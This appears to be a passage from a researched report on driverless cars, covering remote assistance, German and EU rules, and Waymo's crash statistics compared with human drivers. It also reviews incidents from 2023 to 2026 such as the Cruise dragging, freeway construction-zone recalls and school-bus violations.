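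A car that meets the German test values starts braking after 0.1 seconds and reaches a deceleration of 6 m/s² 0.3 seconds later. After two seconds it has slowed to about 12 km/h. An agent would normally take even longer to react than this comparison assumes, because nobody normally watches each of 43 cars, and an agent who has just opened a video feed needs time to understand what it shows.

Both the German rules and Waymo leave such cases to the car, which has to recognise the child, brake and, if necessary, choose a path without relying on the remote human. No one in the control centre therefore takes the role of the responsible driver in rule 8, who decides in the situation whom to endanger.

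### Missing context, queues and hidden work

Critics have three main objections to remote assistance. The first is that staff may lack context, because they see what the cameras show but do not feel the road or know the neighbourhood. At the Senate hearing, Markey objected that the information agents receive could be out of date and that staff abroad created security risks. Waymo replied that its agents hold driving licences, undergo background checks and only give advice, while the car keeps checking its surroundings. This reply addresses the worry about delay well, but it is less convincing on context, because the car requests help when it cannot interpret the situation well enough on its own.

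Queues are a more serious problem. If each of 3,000 cars needs 30 seconds of help once an hour, 25 agents are busy on average, and a staff of 70 can easily cope. But if all the cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits more than 21 minutes. Many cars can ask at once because the same event often confuses them. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a surge of requests delayed Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights. Waymo then changed the software so that cars would need to ask less often in a power cut.

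An operator can also hire more agents, but it would have to pay most of them to wait for a rare event. The German requirement that approval be possible "at all times" does not settle whether a 20-minute wait is acceptable. A stopped car may be safe for its passengers but still block an ambulance.

Cars described as "driverless" can still rely heavily on human work. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car and that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles (4 to 8 km). Vogt replied that assistance took up only a small share of driving time and was already so rare that reducing it further would save little money. These accounts can both be true, because a car that gets a few seconds of advice every few kilometres drives itself almost all the time but might complete few trips without human help.

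German authorities could settle such disputes more easily because Level 4 cars there must record when and how often somebody approves an alternative manoeuvre. However, only the authorities may collect these data, and only to check compliance with regulatory approvals, so the public might never see a comparison between operators.

### Germany in December 2026

Kizilirmak (2026) notes in *Robotaxis in Deutschland* that German law already allows robotaxis in principle, but they are still being tested. On 27 April 2026, almost five years after the law took effect, the federal motor transport authority told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit. The authority had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and public transport companies were running around 15 pilot projects with buses and shuttles.

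The most prominent test is in Hamburg, where MOIA, a Volkswagen subsidiary, began carrying members of the public in self-driving electric vans, the ID. Buzz AD, in July 2026. According to Popa (2026), in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, up to five vans served about 10 square kilometres at first, with plans for ten vans and about 36 square kilometres. Rides are free. The vans pick passengers up at set points, and passengers going the same way may share a van.

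By early December, more than 1,000 people in Hamburg could book these rides, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. Hochbahn, the city's transport company, is testing ten vehicles of its own and hopes to carry its first employees from January 2027. The €52 million joint project was due to end in October 2026 but now runs until June 2027.

All these vehicles still have safety drivers, because a German test permit for Level 4 requires a technical supervisor who is on site and can override the system. Hamburg therefore provides evidence about how well the vans drive but very little about remote supervision. A safety driver can correct an error that the van has not detected, which a supervisor waiting for a request from the van cannot do.

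Kellerhoff (2026), in *Lidls fahrerloser Lkw*, describes an electric Level 4 lorry without a cab that the supermarket chain Lidl uses in Hesse with the motor transport authority's approval. That approval may be a test permit rather than Germany's first operating permit.

It will take longer to put larger numbers of vehicles on the road. Volkswagen plans to start series production of the ID. Buzz AD in Hanover in 2027, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). After the inspection company TÜV carried out a successful test drive in Berlin in June 2026, Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Revolution im Nahverkehr* gave 2028 as a possible start for such vehicles in public transport.

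### The remaining legal obstacles

German companies complain more about the work of complying with the 2021 law than about the law itself. They fear that each state will handle operating areas differently. Public transport operators also worry about software updates, because the motor transport authority must approve changes to a permitted vehicle before anyone uses them. Their association, the VDV, wants to exempt updates that only improve comfort. But it is hard to show that a change has no effect on safety. A smoother braking program, for example, may also make the car stop later.

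A company that carries passengers commercially also needs a licence under the passenger transport act and must have its place of business in Germany. MOIA has argued that the leaner rules in the United States and China give those countries an advantage. But Fraunhofer IAO found Germany's basic legal framework sufficient and attributed the remaining problems to its procedures. The law alone therefore does not explain why no operating permit existed by April 2026. Manufacturers also have to produce a vehicle that meets the requirements and prove that it does.

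EU rules limit how quickly driverless cars can expand. Since 2022 a manufacturer has been able to get EU-wide approval for a Level 4 vehicle, but only in small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. The European Commission justified the cap by the technical difficulties and the small number of vehicles available, and said it would develop rules for larger series by July 2024. The cap still applied in May 2026, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Companies such as the supplier Continental want the EU to lift the cap.

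The EU rules cover automated parking and vehicles that serve a defined area or a fixed route. They also cover vehicles that a person can drive manually at other times. These vehicles may switch between human and automated driving only when stationary, so nobody has to take over while the vehicle is moving.

No UN regulation for Level 4 cars was in force yet in early December 2026. A UN working party agreed in January on a draft for automated driving systems, which would measure them against a competent and careful human driver, and the responsible UN forum was due to vote on it in June. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after governments are formally notified, so even on that schedule manufacturers could not use the new rules before 2027.

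## How often driverless cars crash compared with human drivers

Whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers depends on which human drivers they are compared with. Crash statistics describe the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk or on the phone. Lawmakers and engineers often prefer to use a careful and attentive driver as the benchmark. This driver is closer to the German commission's responsible driver, but exists only as a legal standard or a computer model. There is now extensive evidence comparing driverless cars with the average driver, though nearly all of it concerns one company.

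### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had on ordinary streets with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

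| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Based on the rates, Waymo's cars had three crashes involving serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large.

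### Building the human benchmark

The human figures come from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where the company's cars had driven little.

Comparisons also have to use crashes that are recorded in the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, however slight. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, 41 per cent of its reported crashes changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers rarely call the police about such minor crashes, so the company focuses on those that injure someone or set off an airbag.

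NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human rate from police reports by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower instead of 82 per cent. Waymo's rate of crashes in which an airbag deploys is also 82 per cent lower, and that comparison needs no correction for unreported crashes.

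Location matters even more. On the streets Waymo uses, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. The researchers therefore give more weight to human data from the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

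The crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers must also use the same unit. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo counts its own cars in crashes, so the human rate must count vehicles in crashes too. The number of human-driven vehicles in crashes is about 1.8 times the number of crashes, so using the number of crashes instead would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

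Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car had no contact with anyone, because police records do not list vehicles that nobody touched. This exclusion favours the company. A stopped Waymo may cause other drivers to collide as they steer around it, as happened on a San Francisco freeway in October 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The police records also omit human drivers who cause crashes this way, but a fleet that often stops in awkward places may cause more of them.

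### Which crashes disappear

The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash. The table shows injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
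| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, which might suggest that its cars brake abruptly and surprise the people behind them. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied the reports that all US operators of automated driving systems (ADS) file with NHTSA. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into another vehicle 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one vehicle in front and one behind.

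If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's 88 crashes, the Waymo hit someone in about 9 of them and was hit in about 79. Human drivers would have had about 85 of each kind. On this rough estimate, Waymo's cars seldom run into anyone, and other drivers run into them about as often as they run into anyone else. If abrupt braking were a serious problem, Waymo's cars should have been hit well over 85 times.

### Checks from outside the company

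The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers went through reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents on private land and cases in which the automation was off. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police, and decided that this was so for only 22 per cent of 736 crashes.

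Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68 per cent lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. For injury crashes, Waymo's rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to the company's own figure.

The results vary more by city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property, and a minor bump to a car covered in expensive sensors can easily cost enough to be reportable. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but the sample covered only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes. Electrek reported that Waymo's crashes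 were more likely than human drivers' crashes to have happened in the dark, which could reflect when people order taxis.

Insurance claims are a different kind of evidence because they depend partly on who was responsible. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those against human drivers in the same areas. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent compared with people driving recent models, so newer cars do not explain most of Waymo's advantage.

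The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed reports on 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 more, somebody hit it from another direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and in the remaining four, fault was mixed or unclear. When the Waymo contributed to a crash, it was usually by being too cautious, for example by stopping where it should not have.

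However, the operators write those reports themselves, which is a weakness. Jang used a language model to determine from the narratives which vehicle had hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model's results matched in only seven. Jang attributed this to the way operators had framed the events. Understanding AI's count may therefore be somewhat biased in Waymo's favor, although a narrative could hardly reverse the vehicles' roles in a collision at a red light.

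### Empty cars

About half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven on the way to the next customer, when there is no occupant to be hurt. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would expect robotaxis to cause a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis simply because they carry fewer people. A robotaxi that is empty half the time and otherwise carries one passenger has 0.5 occupants on average, while a taxi with a driver and the same passengers has 1.5.

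In the crashes Jang compared, someone was injured in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had someone on board, the share was 44 per cent. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless cars and human drivers.

Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is partly due to cars driving empty, but most of it would remain without that effect. If crashes with empty Waymos had injured people as often as crashes with occupied ones, injury crashes would rise by about 56 per cent, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82 to roughly 72 per cent. Waymo also notes that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large. Having one less person in the car who could be hurt improves safety, but it does not show that the software judges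 traffic well.

### Other operators

No comparable rate exists for any other company, because US rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox between 2021 and 2024, but without the mileage, nobody can tell whether those numbers are high or low.

Tesla reported no robotaxi injury crashes to NHTSA between August 2025 and mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI, but it withholds the descriptions of the crashes it does report. Zoox reported five injury crashes in that period, and May Mobility, which runs shuttles in several smaller cities, reported two. Some of these cars had a safety driver.

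The Chinese company Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. That would be enough for a useful comparison of injury crashes, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said censors take down posts about automated cars crashing.

Jang compared the types of crashes the cars have, which doesn't require mileage data. Across all operators, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of the cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This agrees with Waymo's figures. But a fleet could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo and ten times as many per mile, so the method cannot show whether Zoox or Tesla is safe.

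### How many miles it takes to count deaths

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles may settle little. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its safety. If people die at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of no deaths in m miles is e^(−λm). A fleet with no deaths can claim with 95 per cent confidence to be no worse than human drivers once that probability has fallen to 5 per cent:

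m = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3.0 ÷ λ

Kalra and Paddock used the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of 275 million miles. The 2025 rate was almost the same, at 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. This lower rate raises the requirement to 294 million miles.

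Waymo has nearly driven that far. By the time its cars had covered about 127 million miles, they had been in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either, according to Zipper (2026) in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. In one, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, and a different car then hit him.

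The total by June 2026 was probably two or three. Waymo's figures imply only three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, although they leave out crashes without contact and any for which the company was still waiting for a police report. Each fatal crash increases the distance a fleet needs:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at the 2026 rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 294 million |
| 1 | 465 million |
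| 2 | 617 million |
| 3 | 760 million |

By this test, there is no evidence that Waymo is deadlier than human drivers, but Waymo has not yet shown that it isn't. At the national rate, one would expect 2.8 deaths in 271.3 million miles.

Dividing miles by deaths is misleading when there are so few deaths. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by two deaths and concluded that its death rate was higher than that of the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles per death. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, Waymo would now have one per 136 million and look better than the current average of 98 million. A third death would bring it to one per 90 million and make it look slightly worse than average.

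Waymo's deaths per mile also can't be compared directly with the national rate. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national rate counts that death once against the miles of both cars. When one of the cars is a Waymo, the whole death is counted against Waymo's miles alone, which makes the company look worse than it is. However, the national rate also makes Waymo look better, because it includes rural roads and freeways, where traffic is fast and crashes are more often fatal than on the city streets where Waymo mostly drives.

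Showing that a fleet is clearly safer takes even longer. If driverless cars killed half as many people per mile as human drivers do, they would need to cover about 1.2 billion miles, with around six deaths, before the difference became statistically convincing. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would need more than four more years to reach even the lower figure.

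### Fatal crashes replayed in simulation

Engineers can test the software in simulations of past crashes instead of waiting for new deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own system in a simulation. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

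The perfect score is limited evidence that the software reacts well to danger. Many people who start fatal crashes are speeding, drunk or running a red light, and software avoids those crashes simply by obeying traffic rules. How it responds to someone else's mistake is a better test.

For that test, Waymo developed a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). This driver is never tired, drunk or distracted, and begins to brake or steer as soon as an attentive person would recognise the danger. In Waymo's 2022 study of reconstructed fatal crashes, the model avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent.

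The simulated attentive driver in that study avoided more than half of the fatal crashes, so most of the benefit came from paying attention. The smaller difference between the machine and that simulated driver is the better measure of whether the machine can replace an alert driver in this task.

NIEON models only how people respond once a conflict has begun, so it leaves out how an experienced driver slows down beforehand because a ball has rolled into the road. The test also uses only crashes in which a human failed, so it includes no situations that people handle easily but software might misread, such as a flooded street.

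### The careful driver in law

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems, defines a careful driver by a few numbers used in a calculation. When another vehicle cuts in on a motorway and has moved more than 37.5 cm from the centre of its own lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then need 0.6 seconds to reach full force, a deceleration of 0.774 g or about 7.6 m/s². With a speed difference of 30 km/h, this driver needs a gap of about 16.5 metres, or two seconds to collision, to avoid a crash. The system is not expected to avoid a collision that this driver could not have avoided.

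The model is useful because engineers can test software against it thousands of times and everyone gets the same result. But the modelled driver only brakes, never steers, and responds to just a few movements by other vehicles in ordinary motorway traffic. It has no response to a police officer or a closed lane, and it does not slow down early when a lorry indicates.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader standard. It requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts have long judged motorists by nearly the same phrase. The standard covers everything a good driver does, including anticipating hazards and interpreting unusual scenes, but it specifies no reaction time or braking value that a laboratory could check.

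The British standard is stricter than a comparison with average drivers. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for careful and competent drivers, because official statistics do not show how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. The size of Waymo's advantage over average drivers still gives some indication of how it compares with careful ones. For the remaining drivers to match Waymo's injury crash rate, careless drivers would have to account for about 82 per cent of human injury crashes, even if they covered hardly any distance. That share seems too high, especially since careful drivers also suffer crashes that others cause.

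### What the critics dispute

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that he did not have enough information to say whether Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. He wanted raw data and controlled experiments, and objected that the company decided what to release. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Anyone can download its mileage by district and every crash's identification number. The IIHS study has since provided the kind of outside analysis that was missing when Liu spoke, but it still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS president David Harkey considers the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but thinks the federal data system is too weak to monitor a large expansion.

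Liu also thought it unfair to compare cars that mostly use streets with a 35 mph (56 km/h) limit to people who drive everywhere. Waymo's benchmark largely addresses this objection for the streets it covers, because it includes human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same districts. It cannot support any conclusion about freeways, snow or cities where the cars do not yet drive.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that safety figures mean little without information on how much remote staff help. Waymo answers that the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry practice. But an audit of procedures does not measure how often the staff prevent a mistake. Remote agents respond far too slowly to be the reason the cars avoid so many collisions at intersections. They may well help cars avoid other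 dangerous situations, for example by telling them which lane is closed, so the crash rate measures the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff.

A new software version might be much worse than the one with the good safety record, so Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major changes. That requirement would be almost impossible to meet for deaths, because at the rate Waymo was driving in early 2026, each version would need about 17 months without a death. Injury crashes are frequent enough to reveal a serious deterioration much sooner. Waymo also says it tests every major update on the road and in simulation before releasing it.

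The average crash rate can also stay low despite a rare but alarming error. If an update caused one additional serious injury per 100 million miles, Waymo's serious-injury rate would double from about 0.01 to 0.02 per million miles and still be 90 per cent below the human benchmark. Residents might reasonably object if that injury came from a mistake no human would make. Liu says about 95 per cent of the situations in which automated cars crash or cannot continue are routine for people. Automated cars can crash less often than human drivers and still fail at tasks people find easy, because humans and machines make different mistakes.

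Lower crash rates may not reduce the number of people hurt if robotaxis lead to more driving. The extra driving is unlikely to matter much when robotaxis replace car trips. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, robotaxis would have to drive 5.6 times as far as the cars they replaced before injury crashes increased. But when a passenger takes a robotaxi instead of a train, the trip adds miles without taking a human driver off the road.

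### From crash rates to judgement

These figures measure reacting to danger better than they measure the other two abilities that make up a driver's judgement. The large reductions in crashes at intersections and with pedestrians would be hard to achieve with slow or unreliable responses, and the simulations also suggest that the cars react well. But crash rates also depend on how often emergencies arise. A car that keeps to the speed limit and has no drunk driver gets into fewer emergencies, so it would have a better record than the average driver even if it braked no faster.

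Crash statistics include a car's misjudgment of an unusual scene only when it ends in a collision. Driving past a stopped school bus without hitting a child does not add to the crash rate, and neither does blocking an ambulance. To assess how well a car interprets such scenes, regulators need records of near misses, traffic violations and obstructions, but human benchmarks cover these much less well than they cover injuries.

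Crash rates provide almost no information about how self-driving software chooses between harms. A report to NHTSA describes what the car hit, but not which alternatives the software evaluated or how it weighted harm to the people involved. Even if it did, three crashes with serious or fatal injuries would be too few to show a pattern. In at least two of Waymo's fatal crashes, another road user hit the Waymo car from behind, so the software had little to choose between.

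## Situations that driverless cars have misjudged, 2023 to 2026

Recall filings, regulators' orders and accident investigations describe many situations that driverless cars misjudged but that crash statistics leave out. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its driving software must report it to NHTSA as a recall, even if an update fixes it without a workshop visit. Several filings describe cars that detected the important object but still responded wrongly.

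### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in central San Francisco. When the light turned green, both set off. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the path of the Cruise taxi, and fled. The taxi braked but still struck her at about 30 km/h.

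The Cruise car stopped, then started moving again to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the collision, and Cruise published the results in January 2024. The software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact. It was programmed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it searched for a place to pull over. A side camera had captured the woman's legs, but after the impact the software did not classify them as part of a person or keep track of them.

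The rule to clear the lane, which is often right after a minor crash, did not fit this situation. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. A person knows that someone who was just in front of the car and is no longer visible may be under it.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a collision of this kind. Cruise estimated that the old software would have caused a similar collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles.

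By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended the company's driverless permits. It did so on 24 October because it considered the cars unsafe and said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide two days later. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, which left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Cruise never resumed driverless rides, so the corrected software was never tested in driverless service.

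### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones lasted much longer, and it returned after a recall that was meant to end it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
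| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates all its driverless cars and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
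| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways; Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall |

The filing for the first recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 cars and describes two failures. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, they either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Software that gives too much weight to avoiding a lorry drifting out of its lane, for example, may treat a gap between two cones as free space.

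Elliot Slade, a passenger in a driverless car in May, wrote in a post that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police, and that he had felt "utterly helpless" (reproduced in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). A company representative eventually called the car, and Slade and his fiancée got out, according to The Washington Times (2026).

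A competent driver would probably have stayed in the open lane and braked for whatever was ahead. Drivers do enter roadworks by mistake, but when they see workers and parked machinery, they normally slow right down and look for a way out. According to the filing, Waymo's cars could continue "at speed".

In June Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow down when the car might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. According to Barmann, the cars were due back on Bay Area freeways around the start of August.

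Within about two months, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the new recall documents, which list eleven incidents over 40 days in the autumn. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of them.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In the incident of 6 November, highway patrol vehicles were carrying out a "traffic break", in which officers drive slowly ahead of traffic to hold it back, for example so that somebody can clear debris from the road. The Waymo tried to pass them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to force it to slow down.

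A planner that uses only positions and speeds treats a patrol car running a traffic break as an ordinary slow vehicle that it can overtake. Human drivers stay behind because they understand that the officer is driving slowly to slow them down.

The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when the software detected that the car might be in a construction zone. The improvement may therefore never have taken effect on an otherwise ordinary stretch of Interstate 280.

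### California's order

Five days later, the DMV changed Waymo's permit to prohibit driverless testing and rides on the state's freeways. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly driven into zones where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has corrected the deficiencies. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable.

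The order applied only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin the same day. It continued to offer rides on city streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to its low crash rates. Nobody outside the company can compare how often its cars and human drivers enter closed lanes, because that requires the freeway mileage and a count of human mistakes that no police force keeps. The DMV could justify its order without that comparison, because road workers are safe only if practically nobody drives into the closed lane, and Waymo had already told regulators once that it had fixed the problem.

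The November recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the entire fleet. Rivers reports that Waymo had no software fix for the closed-lane problem by the end of the month, so it has temporarily removed freeways from the cars' operating area. California's restriction still seemed to apply in early December.

### Stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign from its side. On a road without a central divider, drivers in both directions generally have to stop and wait until the signals are off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped correctly but drove on too early.

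The filing for the December 2025 recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no trouble at school buses until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Afterwards, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to make room. The software had recognised the bus and its signals but misjudged what the bus driver wanted other traffic to do.

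Waymo corrected this between 5 and 17 November 2025 by giving the duty to stay stopped priority over the aim of keeping out of the way. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. Austin's school district counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. According to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem, and in one case a student was still in the road.

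The violations also continued because of human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the morning of 12 January. The car prompted a remote agent in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs.

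Five human drivers passed the same bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo moved, though a competent driver would have waited. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. Comparing the cars with human drivers is a fair way to judge whether the cars make the roads more dangerous. It is less helpful for judging whether they interpret the scene correctly, since the human drivers probably knew what a stop sign on a bus means and ignored it or were not looking.

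In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the remedy had been adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, Bot Mutiny, 2026). Later changes may therefore have worked, though a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has determined what caused the later incidents.

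### Hand signals, floods and dark traffic lights

Three further cases each exposed a different gap.

| Situation | What the car did | What a competent driver would probably do | Waymo's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A police officer directs traffic and then disappears from view | Followed the officer's directions at first but did not stay stopped | Wait until the officer is visible again | Software update, completed on 6 November 2026 |
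| Water covers a lane on a faster road | Slowed down but might not stop | Stop or turn round | Limits on driving in bad weather, and updated maps |
| A power cut switches off traffic lights across San Francisco | Often crossed correctly, but sometimes waited for a remote agent to confirm | Stop, then take turns with the other drivers | Software that takes account of a regional power cut |

The case of the hidden officer ended in a collision. According to Waymo, as reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An instruction to wait still applies when a lorry passes between the officer and the driver, but software that bases each decision mainly on what its sensors detect at that moment may disregard it. The second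 November recall, for manual traffic control, also covers all 4,488 cars. Waymo had finished the update about two weeks before it filed the recall, so there has been little time for the problem to return.

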